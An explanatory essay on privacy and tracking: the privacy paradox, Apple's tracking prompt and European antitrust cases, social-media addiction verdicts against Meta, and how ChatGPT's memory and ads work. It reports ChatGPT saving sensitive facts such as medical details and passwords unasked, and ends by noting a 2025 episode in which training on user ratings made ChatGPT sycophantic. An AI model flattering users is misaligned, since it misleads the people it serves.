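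Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, reports a talk in which Doctorow doubted that AI would justify its costs. His best-known idea, "enshittification", describes how platforms decay, and it applies even if AI is as useful as its makers hope. A platform first attracts users, perhaps by promising to respect their privacy, then betrays them to its business customers, and finally exploits those customers too. Users stay because leaving is hard. An assistant that had spent years learning someone's habits would be especially hard to leave, unless the user could take what it had learned to a competitor.

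## Pushback: tracking prompts, privacy law and the Los Angeles verdict

Zuboff argues that using a free service does not mean agreeing to be tracked. But many people who say they value privacy give away their data for very little, a mismatch that researchers call the privacy paradox. A strict believer in revealed preference would conclude that these people don't really care about privacy. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* cites studies of the paradox going back to 2001 and reports that academics and policymakers still disagree about how privacy concerns affect what people share.

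### Pizza and gift cards

In the fall of 2014, a student project offered every MIT undergraduate $100 in bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment as part of the giveaway, described in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

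The students also had to pick a digital wallet, and some wallets exposed more of their transactions than others. The sign-up page listed the wallets in random order, and this order affected which one students picked, often against their stated privacy preferences. More information about the trade-offs didn't bring their choices closer to those preferences. Athey and colleagues conclude that "notice and choice", the policy of telling people about data collection and letting them decide, is unlikely to protect them.

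The pizza result is weak evidence that students don't value their own privacy, because the addresses belonged to their friends. The wallet result is a problem for inferring preferences from choices, because if the order of a list can change what someone picks, the pick partly reflects that order.

In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein measured how large such effects can be. They offered mall shoppers two gift cards, an anonymous one worth $10 and one worth $12 that would link purchases to the shopper's name. Anyone who ended up with the $10 card had given up $2 for privacy.

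| How shoppers got the offer | Ended up with the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Received the $10 card and could swap it | 52% |
| Chose between the two, anonymous card listed first | 42% |
| Chose between the two, anonymous card listed second | 27% |
| Received the $12 card and could swap it | 10% |

Suppose privacy is worth v dollars to a shopper, and giving up the card they already hold feels like losing s dollars. Someone holding the $10 card keeps it if v is more than 2 − s. Someone holding the $12 card swaps it only if v is more than 2 + s. If the groups are alike and s is the same for everyone, v is above 2 − s for 52% of shoppers and above 2 + s for 10%. The 42% in between would keep whichever card the researchers gave them, so a system that watched them choose would mostly learn which card they had started with.

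These shoppers knew what they were trading, but someone who accepts tracking on a news site usually doesn't know that losing bidders in the ad auction also receive the data, or that a broker may sell it years later. A choice shows only what someone prefers among the options as they understand them. So when people give away data, that is poor evidence that they consent to everything companies then do with it, though it is some evidence that they won't put much effort into protecting it.

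### What Apple's prompt changed

Apple in effect ran a much larger test in April 2021, when it introduced App Tracking Transparency. Every iPhone has an advertising ID that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps. Before the change, an app could read the ID unless the user had found and turned on a setting that limited ad tracking. Now the app has to ask permission to track the user's activity "across other companies' apps and websites", and the user taps either "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow". Users can also stop all apps from asking.

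*Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effectively a move from opt-out to opt-in. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* explains that consent rates are higher under opt-out because people tend to stay with the status quo. According to AppsFlyer, which sells ad measurement, 25% to 30% of users had chosen to limit ad tracking under the old system. The rest remained trackable, many of them probably without knowing the setting existed.

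Estimates of how many people allow tracking under the new system vary widely. PPC Land (2026) cites early reports of 11% to 15%. The measurement company Adjust (2026) reports an average of 38% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. AppsFlyer's figure is 50%, according to Advanced Television's *Data* (2025).

Much of the gap comes from whom each company counts. Adjust counts only users who saw the prompt. AppsFlyer likewise leaves out children and people who have blocked all requests, although blocking them is also a refusal. AdExchanger attributes some of the lower figures to data from apps that had not asked their users. Suppose an app has 100 users, of whom 15 can't see a prompt, 25 haven't been asked yet, and 30 of the remaining 60 tap "Allow". The opt-in rate is 50% among users who were asked and 30% among all users.

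Apps also choose when to show the tracking prompt, and AppsFlyer found a slightly higher opt-in rate when it appeared after the user had already done something in the app.

Even 50% would overstate how much advertisers can see. To connect an ad in one app with a purchase in another, they need permission in both. If each app gets permission from 38% of its users and the two decisions are independent, advertisers can follow only 14% of users (0.38 × 0.38) from ad to purchase. The true share is probably higher, because someone who allows one app to track them is more likely to allow another.

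Even by the highest estimate, about half of the people asked refuse when refusing takes one tap. This is good evidence that many people would rather not be followed between apps, but it doesn't show how strongly they feel, since refusing had no downside they could see. It also doesn't show what they think about an app watching what they do inside it, because the prompt doesn't cover that.

### Who paid for it

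Suppose a small shoe shop advertises on Instagram. Before the tracking prompt, the shop's app could report each purchase with the buyer's advertising ID. Meta matched the ID to an Instagram user, learned what sort of person buys these shoes, and showed the ad to more people like that. When most buyers refuse tracking, Meta gets far fewer matches and its software learns more slowly. This hurts the shoe shop more than a large retailer, because the shop may make only a few sales a week.

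Meta had campaigned against the prompt in newspaper ads on behalf of small businesses. The campaign was self-interested, but its argument had some truth. Guy Aridor and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024) that online shops that depended heavily on Meta's ads lost revenue compared with less dependent shops, and that small shops did worst.

In February 2022, Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in sales that year, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. The loss didn't last, and Meta brought in more than $200 billion in 2025. Spending on iPhone ads also recovered. It grew 26% from 2023 to 2024, according to AppsFlyer data reported by IT Brief UK, compared with 10% on Android phones, which had no such prompt. So most advertisers could partly replace the cross-app tracking they had defended as essential.

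Most free apps stayed free after Apple introduced its tracking prompt, though some in the industry had feared that users would have to pay for them. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, which PPC Land covered, compared Apple's App Store with Google's and found that the prompt raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, or about one app in 1,400.

How much privacy people gained is less clear. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and found about as much tracking software as before. Some apps had started to recognize phones by other technical details. But *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), by Bo Bian and colleagues, found a concrete benefit. After the prompt arrived, complaints about financial fraud fell more in places with more iPhone users, by about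 3% for a 10% higher share of iPhones. That would make sense if criminals had been using leaked or purchased data to pick victims, though it is hard to rule out entirely that other differences between iPhone users and other people explain the result.

### The competition cases against Apple

Apple also sells ads, and it exempted its own from the prompt on the grounds that it doesn't combine data from different companies. Apple uses what people do within its own services, which gives it plenty of data that a small publisher lacks. Where Apple needs consent for personalized ads, it asks with a different prompt.

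In 2025 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, took the preliminary view that this difference might amount to unlawful self-preferencing. According to PPC Land, it objected that the prompt for other companies' apps had a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", while Apple's own prompt used the phrase "personalised advertising". The two prompts also ordered their buttons differently and gave different amounts of space to explaining the advantages of sharing data. The authority thought these differences steered people toward refusing other companies' prompts and accepting Apple's.

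The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, raised a related complaint in *Decision 25-D-02* (2025). European privacy law requires more information than Apple's prompt can hold, so publishers also have to show their own consent window. The authority found that users had to refuse tracking only once but agree to it twice, and it fined Apple €150 million. The French privacy regulator had advised that a small change to the prompt would fix the problem without weakening anyone's protection.

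Italy followed with a fine of about €98 million in December 2025, which Apple said it would appeal (Ferrari and Hirst, 2025, *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules*). Germany's Bundeskartellamt chose a redesign over a fine. In August 2026 it made Apple's commitments binding, and Apple has four months from formal service of the decision to carry them out. Apple will remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking". Publishers, who now have a sentence or two to make their case, will get up to 4,000 characters and may combine both requests in one prompt. The commitments last seven years and apply only in Germany.

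The complainants overstate this win. According to PPC Land, the case ended without a formal finding of infringement, and Apple still rejects the authority's view. But *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026), a press release from the German advertising association ZAW, describes a clear antitrust finding. Cases in Poland and Romania were still open in August, and ZAW (2026) mentions proceedings in Portugal and Brazil.

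None of these authorities objected to asking people about tracking. Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, said it was "expressly not our aim" to get as many people as possible to consent. But if the authorities are right about the wording, the 38% who allow tracking partly reflects a hand symbol, just as the earlier 70% to 75% partly reflected a setting that few people looked for. Consent rates in Germany after the redesign may give some idea how much the old wording mattered, although the comparison will be complicated by the 4,000 characters publishers have to persuade people.

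### "Consent or pay" in Europe

European law deals with some of these problems by defining consent narrowly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and given through a statement or a clear action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count. A company therefore can't treat continued use of its service as consent, even if an economist might see it as evidence of agreement. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it.

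Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under EU law, and Meta tried two others first. It argued that personalized ads were part of its contract with users. The Irish regulator rejected that argument in January 2023 and fined Meta €390 million. Meta then relied on its "legitimate interests". In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that those interests did not justify using people's data for personalized ads without their consent. The court added that users who refuse consent must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

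Meta based its next offer on those words. From November 2023, Europeans could consent to personalized ads or pay €9.99 a month, or more on phones, for versions of Facebook and Instagram without ads. The privacy group noyb objected that almost nobody pays in such a situation, citing industry figures showing that 99.9% of visitors accept tracking when the alternative costs €1.99. Compared with the 38% who accept it when refusing is free, this suggests that most people dislike tracking, but not enough to pay to avoid it. It could also mean that people resent paying for something they think they already have a right to.

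In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent by offering only these two options. It recommended a third, free option with ads that don't depend on tracking behavior. Meta cut its prices that November and added a free version with "less personalized ads". These ads still use some data, such as what a person views during the session.

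A second law, the Digital Markets Act, requires the largest platforms to offer an equivalent, less personalized service to people who refuse to have their data combined. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the act for the two-option offer, and Meta said it would appeal. After negotiations, the Commission announced in December 2025 that, starting in January 2026, Meta would let users choose between full personalization and sharing less data for more limited personalization.

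Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticizes the Commission for preferring private agreements with large platforms to decisions that others can contest in court. The criticism seems fair, since other companies would also have learned from a formal ruling what they must offer. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 the Commission and the Board were still working on joint guidelines about consent.

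### Google keeps the third-party cookie

Websites have no equivalent of Apple's prompt that works across all browsers. Third-party cookies let a company recognize the same browser on many sites. Safari and Firefox were already restricting them when Google said in January 2020 that Chrome would phase them out within two years. Google postponed the phase-out several times. In July 2024 it proposed to ask users to choose instead, and in April 2025 it dropped that idea too. Later in 2025, it retired most of the tools it had developed to replace the cookies. Chrome users can still block third-party cookies in their settings.

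Google had reasons besides its own revenue to keep the cookies. Britain's competition authority had been investigating since 2021 whether removing them would hurt rival ad companies more than Google, because Google has so many logged-in users. The Apple cases raised much the same worry, that a company controlling a browser or phone can protect people from other companies' tracking while continuing its own.

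As a result, the same person is harder to track across the web in Safari than in Chrome. Few people choose a browser for its cookie policy, so we can't infer that Chrome users mind tracking less.

### The Los Angeles trial

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury considered a complaint about how the same companies had designed Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers said the design of the two platforms encouraged compulsive use, a claim that did not depend on any invasion of her privacy.

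The jury had to decide whether Meta and YouTube had been negligent and whether their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. In California, a substantial factor has to be more than trivial but doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The jury found against both companies. It awarded $3 million for the harm and another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Punitive damages in California require malice, oppression or fraud, so the jury thought the companies' conduct was worse than negligence.

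Jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg set goals of raising the time people spent on Meta's apps by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta once had such goals but had since changed its approach. YouTube had presented its 2012 switch to watch time as a way to give viewers what they wanted, but Kaley's lawyers used such goals as evidence that a company wanted children to keep watching whether or not it was good for them.

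A goal of increasing time spent fits either interpretation, so the important evidence is what a company does when its own research suggests that the extra time is unwanted or harmful.

Meta's main defense was that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The experiments described earlier partly support this, because cutting back on social media improved adults' well-being only slightly on average. But a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people, and those experiments mostly did not include children. The jury heard evidence about one person over many years, so its verdict is some evidence that the design harmed her but hardly any evidence of how many other children it has harmed.

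### The free-speech objection

A US law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The judge let Kaley's case go ahead because it was about "product design and other non-speech issues". In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick, a longtime critic of Meta, argues that design can't be separated from content in this way. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would get addicted to it, he argues, so the harm must come from the content.

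The legal scholar Eric Goldman, whom Techdirt quotes, makes a similar point. A social media service offers other people's content, and choosing how to present it is an editorial decision. Search engines rank results, email providers filter spam, and a small forum has to put its posts in some order. If people can sue over each of these as a design choice, Section 230 will no longer protect much. A single lawsuit might force a small forum to close, even though Meta can afford to fight thousands.

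The paint example shows that a feed needs interesting content to be harmful, but the feed's design can also contribute to the harm. In the 2020 experiment, people who could set time limits used the same apps, with the same content, 16% less. Changing autoplay, late-night notifications or the difficulty of setting a limit doesn't require deciding which opinions anyone gets to see.

The objection is much stronger for ranking. A court that held a platform liable for showing a girl too many dieting videos would be judging the choice of videos. The platform might respond by hiding anything about eating disorders, including advice from people who have recovered. A feed's ranking formula is both a design and an editorial policy, and the Los Angeles verdict doesn't settle how to separate the two.

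### After the verdict

In June, the trial judge rejected Meta's and YouTube's requests to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed on July 7, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported the following week that YouTube had also appealed. The appeals could take a long time.

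Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and courts try a few first to help both sides judge what the rest are worth. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that two teenagers whose cases were next in line for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial began in late October, with two plaintiffs who said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with the second plaintiff on October 30, during jury selection. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on November 2 that Snap, the last defendant, had settled too.

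So one jury verdict still has to represent the whole group of personal-injury cases. The settlements suggest that the companies saw a real risk of losing again, but they don't show that the companies were at fault, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

The $6 million award is about what Meta takes in every 16 minutes, but in August Meta agreed to pay nearly all US states and territories up to $18 billion and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), which used an earlier figure, reported that the deal ended a federal trial at which Zuckerberg was expected to testify. The states' case was about features designed to hold young people's attention, so harm to children and steering were both at issue. But adults who would also like less autoplay got nothing comparable,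 which suggests that concern for children drove the result.

### Two verdicts in New Mexico

New Mexico did not join that settlement, and it has won two separate cases against Meta. On March 24, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for what Techdirt quotes as "enabling child exploitation" on its platforms. This case was mainly about danger from other users, and it was further from a complaint about tracking than Kaley's was.

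The second case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair. In September a jury found that Meta had misled people about how it handled their personal information. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports 43,899,720 violations. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219 billion. In October the judge set it at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, with 15% annual interest until Meta pays.

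The judge wrote that Facebook had promised users control of their data and that this "was false" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta replied that the state hadn't shown the statements harmed anyone, called the penalty a tax on speech, and said it would appeal. It had argued for a penalty of at most $3.4 billion. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, calculated that the award was about $12,000 for each person in New Mexico and called it unprecedented.

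Of the American verdicts, this one comes closest to punishing a company for watching people, but the offense was lying about it. A company that had plainly told its users that app developers could take their friends' data might not have broken this law. The privacy experiments suggest that many users would have stayed even if they had been told.

Meta's shares rose 2% after the ruling. Nidhi Hegde, who runs the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate power, told Schuettler that the penalty was "a drop in the bucket" for Meta. Hegde also pointed out that the company was rolling out Muse, an AI assistant it encourages people to trust with their bank accounts and medical information.

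## ChatGPT: memory, advertising and training on user approval

People often tell ChatGPT what they want, whereas a feed has to infer it from their clicks. More than 1.2 billion people use the chatbot each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI stores notes about many of them, uses their conversations to choose ads, and has trained models on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

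### How the memory works

Memory consists of facts and inferences about a user that an assistant stores and uses in later conversations. For example, a man might ask ChatGPT for dinner ideas and mention that his daughter can't eat nuts. If the model predicts that this will be useful again, it sends a short note, such as "User's daughter has a nut allergy", to a built-in tool called "bio". When he asks for cookie recipes a month later, the model can read the note along with his question and suggest recipes without nuts.

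He never has to ask for this, although he can tell ChatGPT to remember or forget something. He can also read and delete the notes in his settings. But deleting the conversation about dinner doesn't necessarily delete the note.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on saved notes and, depending on the user's plan and region, on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. An assistant connected to someone's email may therefore have information that the person never told it.

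### What ChatGPT writes down

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the saved memories in data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had requested under the GDPR and donated. Sixty-five of the users had at least one saved memory, and there were 2,050 memories in total.

ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without a request. The researchers counted a request when the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". The phrases they list are in English, and 60% of the users lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. A larger sample also suggests that requests are rare. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of a request in only 0.6%.

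Dash and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the memories. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health and religion. These figures are rough, because when two of the researchers labeled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74%.

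OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive facts unless asked, but 35% of the participants had health information in memory. Garimella found 23 memories that amounted to medical records, some with drug names and doses, and two that contained a working password or access token. People had typed in this information to get help with a task, and ChatGPT had saved it.

Dash and colleagues found that 52% of memories contain psychological insights, a figure that sounds more intrusive than it is because they defined the term broadly. They used seven categories from research on how people understand other minds, including emotions, beliefs, desires and intentions. One memory recorded a user's fear of failure in making big career decisions, which is intimate information. But "desires" covers ordinary preferences and "intentions" covers plans, so a note that somebody wants short answers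 could count too.

About 65% of the notes in Garimella's sample held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user likes to work, such as "User is learning intermediate Mandarin". He did the analysis in a few hours with AI coding tools and warns that it may contain errors.

### Small shares add up

Only 5.8% of the memories in Garimella's sample identified someone other than the user, such as a child, an ex-partner or a coworker, but 205 of the 766 users (27%) had at least one such memory. The people described in these memories have no way to find out about them or ask ChatGPT to delete them.

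Notes can also identify a person when combined. A city, an employer and a spouse's first name each fit thousands of people, but all three together may fit only one. Garimella had a model rate the re-identification risk for the 577 users with at least three memories. It put 83% of them at medium risk and 2.3% at high risk.

A memory file is much easier to read than a browsing history, both for the user and for anyone else who gets hold of it. That is an improvement on data brokers' labels, which the people they describe usually can't see, but it also makes the file more valuable to a thief.

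### Are the memories accurate?

Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. They checked the memories against conversations, not against people's real traits as in the tests that brokers did so badly on. If a woman asks about insulin for her father and ChatGPT records that she has diabetes, that memory fails the test. If she says she is training for a marathon and gives up a week later, the memory that she is training passes but is soon out of date.

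So the result is good evidence that ChatGPT mostly doesn't invent facts about people, but weaker evidence about whether its notes describe what those people want. Most of the notes record what people said, so they are closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones. ChatGPT still decides which remarks to keep, though, and it may bring up a user's money worries for months after they mention them once, on a bad day.

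Dash and colleagues also tested a way to limit what ChatGPT can learn about users. They trained smaller models to imitate its note-taking and then to reword users' questions before ChatGPT saw them. For example, "I take lithium, can I have ibuprofen?" could become "Does ibuprofen interact with lithium?" More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user, and the rewording kept most of the original meaning. But an assistant that doesn't know someone takes lithium can't warn them about related risks in later conversations.

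### From a conversation to an ad

OpenAI began showing ads to some American adults on February 9, 2026. They appear on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month, but not on the more expensive plans. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at an annualized rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Meta takes in about 200 times that amount. OpenAI's rate comes to less than a dollar a year per weekly user.

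By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, and the ads had reached 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83 countries and said that more than 100,000 advertisers "now use the platform". OpenAI's statement is a weaker claim, because it counts everyone who has run a campaign since the launch, including those who have stopped.

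Suppose a woman on the free plan asks for help with a Mexican dinner for eight. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) and OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describe roughly this process:

1. While one system writes her answer, a separate one turns the conversation into search queries and into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It looks for ads with similar numbers.
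2. A language model reads the chat and nominates ads as well. Advertisers can help by supplying "context hints", descriptions of conversations in which their product might be relevant.
3. Filters remove ads that break a rule, don't fit the chat, seem unlikely to draw a response, or belong to a campaign that has used up its budget.
4. The remaining ads go into an auction, which sets both the winner and the price.
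5. A final check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise the ad appears below the answer with a label.

This is much like YouTube's recommender, except that the auction adds money to the ranking. OpenAI calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score:

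price = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose a meal-kit company bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and a company selling enchilada kits bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9. Multiplying bid by relevance gives scores of 2.0 and 2.7, so the enchilada kit wins despite the lower bid and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or $2.22, for a click. An irrelevant ad can still win if its bid is high enough. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that ads had appeared in unrelated conversations.

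### Which data the ads use

The current chat and basic context, such as general location and language, can affect which ads are shown to everyone who sees ads. Whether other information can also affect them depends on a personalization setting. The table is based on OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| Information | Personalization off | Personalization on |
|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Used | Used |
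| General location and language | Used | Used |
| Ads the user has clicked or hidden | Not used | Used |
| Past chats and memories | Not used | Used, unless the user turns off a second setting |

Reports disagree about whether ad personalization is on by default. Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), a blog post from the week of the launch, reported that it was. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes an offer that users accept or decline. OpenAI's help page explains how to turn personalization off but doesn't state the default. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the first test matched ads partly to past chats, which fits the blog's account. The two reports may also describe different times or places, since OpenAI did not at first offer personalized ads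 in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

The default matters a great deal, as it did for Meta's setting that hid like counts. If ChatGPT's personalization is on by default, the fact that people leave it on is poor evidence that they want their old conversations to influence ads.

### OpenAI's five promises

Before it showed any ads, OpenAI committed to five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads would support its mission of making AI widely available. They would not influence answers. OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them user data. Users could turn off personalization, clear their ad data and always have a way to avoid ads. OpenAI would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it would put trust ahead of revenue.

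The promise about answers has some technical support. The ads run on separate systems, and ChatGPT has no access to the ad below its reply unless the user shares it. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and features, so outside researchers could partly test the promise by asking the same product questions with ads on and off and comparing the answers. This test would detect ads that change individual answers, but not a company-wide decision to make all answers friendlier to shopping.

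The promise about time spent goes against OpenAI's interest, because longer conversations leave room for more ads. The incentive to prolong them is weaker than at a video site, since most advertisers' campaigns are now billed by the click or aim at results such as purchases. OpenAI earns more from a short chat that ends in a click than from a long one that doesn't. But this also gives it an incentive to encourage conversations about things to buy.

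OpenAI also bars ads from appearing near conversations about health, mental health or politics. This rule covers only where an ad appears, and the ads system can use memories. If someone who once mentioned a pregnancy asks for a good vacuum cleaner, that memory could affect the ad they see. OpenAI guarantees that advertisers won't see the memory, but the person may still be unhappy to find that it affected the ad.

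OpenAI has promised to keep ads away from minors, which itself requires profiling users. It estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age they gave, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the topics they discuss. A company that collected less data would be worse at keeping ads away from minors.

In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed the ads. The low dismissal rate is weak evidence, because hardly anyone uses such controls on any platform. The trust measures would be better evidence, but OpenAI did not publish them.

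### How purchases get back to OpenAI

Advertisers send OpenAI information about people, although OpenAI doesn't give advertisers people's chats. Suppose the woman planning the dinner clicks on the ad and buys the enchilada kit. The shop can report the purchase from her browser using the OpenAI Pixel, a piece of code on the shop's website. It can also report the purchase from its own server through OpenAI's *Conversions API*, which OpenAI recommends as more reliable. OpenAI then checks whether she bought the kit soon enough after clicking for the purchase to be credited to the ad.

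OpenAI's *Conversion measurement* describes "advanced matching", in which the shop sends the buyer's contact details in hashed form when the record of the click is incomplete. Hashing turns an email address into a string of characters that is very hard to convert back. But the same address always produces the same string, so a company that already has the address can hash its own copy and check whether the two strings match.

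The reports also help to choose future ads. A shop can ask for buyers, not just clicks, so OpenAI's system has to learn which conversations lead to purchases. Meta had the same arrangement with small shops before Apple's tracking prompt made it harder.

PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reported that OpenAI's policy of April 30, 2026 was the first to state explicitly that the company receives purchase data. That seems to be wrong, because Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy* quotes a paragraph about purchases from the earlier version, published around the time of the launch. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows similar data sharing in Europe and lists showing "more relevant ads" as one purpose, so European users' purchases could in principle affect the ads they see.

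OpenAI's help page explains ads in terms of information that stays within ChatGPT, but advertisers can also use data from elsewhere, such as a shop's record of who bought running shoes last year. They have been able to upload lists of their own customers since June, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), and OpenAI confirmed in August that they were using these "custom audiences". Such lists are a standard tool for narrow targeting, so the safeguards against it that OpenAI promised in February are now more important.

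*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists LiveRamp among the services that send advertisers' sales records to OpenAI, and Kochava among those that measure which ads worked. Most of the matches these two firms previously made between voters and phones were probably wrong, but matching a shop's own buyers by email should be much more accurate.

The same article lists encouraging results, including a WeightWatchers campaign whose cost per new customer was 15.3% below the company's average for search ads. OpenAI and its partners chose which results to publish, and this cost comparison can't show how many of those customers would have joined without seeing the ads. OpenAI is exploring experiments that run ads in some regions and not in others, which can estimate that number.

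### Data that leaves, and outside bidders

OpenAI also advertises itself on other companies' sites. To do this, it shares cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers with marketing partners, along with facts such as whether someone has signed up for the free plan. OpenAI acknowledges that this counts as targeted advertising under some US state laws and lets people opt out. The Keyword reported that marketing cookies are on by default for free users. The shared data doesn't include the content of chats, but using ChatGPT can still affect the ads a person sees elsewhere.

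In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that businesses pay for and that people can talk to after clicking an ad. Someone who has just spent an hour discussing a divorce with ChatGPT may not notice that a law firm is paying for the next chatbot. When a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees those messages.

In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported agreements with two firms whose software lets advertisers buy space across many websites. Both firms take part in the real-time auctions that send people's data even to losing bidders. Advertisers on ChatGPT use the two firms' software to set budgets and place bids, while OpenAI's own ads system remains in control.

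### Meta and Google

Meta decided to use AI conversations for ads before OpenAI had shown any ads. In October 2025 it announced, in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, that from December 16 it would use what people said to its assistant to help choose their posts and ads. Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta excluded topics such as religion, health, sexual orientation and politics. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could be sure of keeping their conversations out of the system only by not talking to the assistant.

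OpenAI uses chats for ads inside ChatGPT, where people at least know that they have been chatting, while Meta uses what someone told an assistant to rank a feed in another app, where the person may not realize that the conversation affects what they see. Meta also combines the conversations with years of records about friends, Likes and viewing.

Google had taken the opposite position on its Gemini assistant. Its privacy pages stated in 2025 that it did not use Gemini chats to show people ads. Google also promised clear notice if that changed, which is a weaker commitment than promising not to change it. Google could wait because it already earns a great deal of money from people's searches.

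### Which parts of ad tech have returned

| Practice | Present in ChatGPT? |
|---|---|
| An auction for each ad slot | Yes |
| Past behavior used to choose ads | Yes, with personalization on |
| Reports of purchases made elsewhere | Yes |
| Targeting of uploaded customer lists | Yes |
| Tracking across other websites | Partly, on sites that report to OpenAI |
| Labels bought from data brokers | Unclear, since OpenAI's policy mentions unnamed "data partners" |
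| A user's data sent to every bidder | No |
| Sale of user profiles | No |
| Paid placement inside the answers | No |

The three clear "no" entries rely on OpenAI's own description of its system. These differences matter because most of the damage in the broker and Cambridge Analytica cases came after data had left the company that collected it. OpenAI has kept its ad business closer to those of Google and Facebook, which sell advertisers access to people but keep the data. That prevents leaks to losing bidders, but it concentrates very personal data in one place.

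ChatGPT also has users' own accounts of their circumstances, which ad networks never had. A data broker might guess from a few page visits that someone is planning a renovation, but a ChatGPT user may have described the budget, the leaking roof and the disagreement with a spouse about whether to move instead. These details can make an ad far more useful to the person, but they would also show a dishonest seller exactly what to say.

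### The update that flattered people

ChatGPT's thumbs-up button resembles a Facebook Like, but OpenAI has used this feedback to change what ChatGPT says as well as to learn what people think of it. In April 2025, training on the clicks contributed to ChatGPT's best-known episode of sycophancy.

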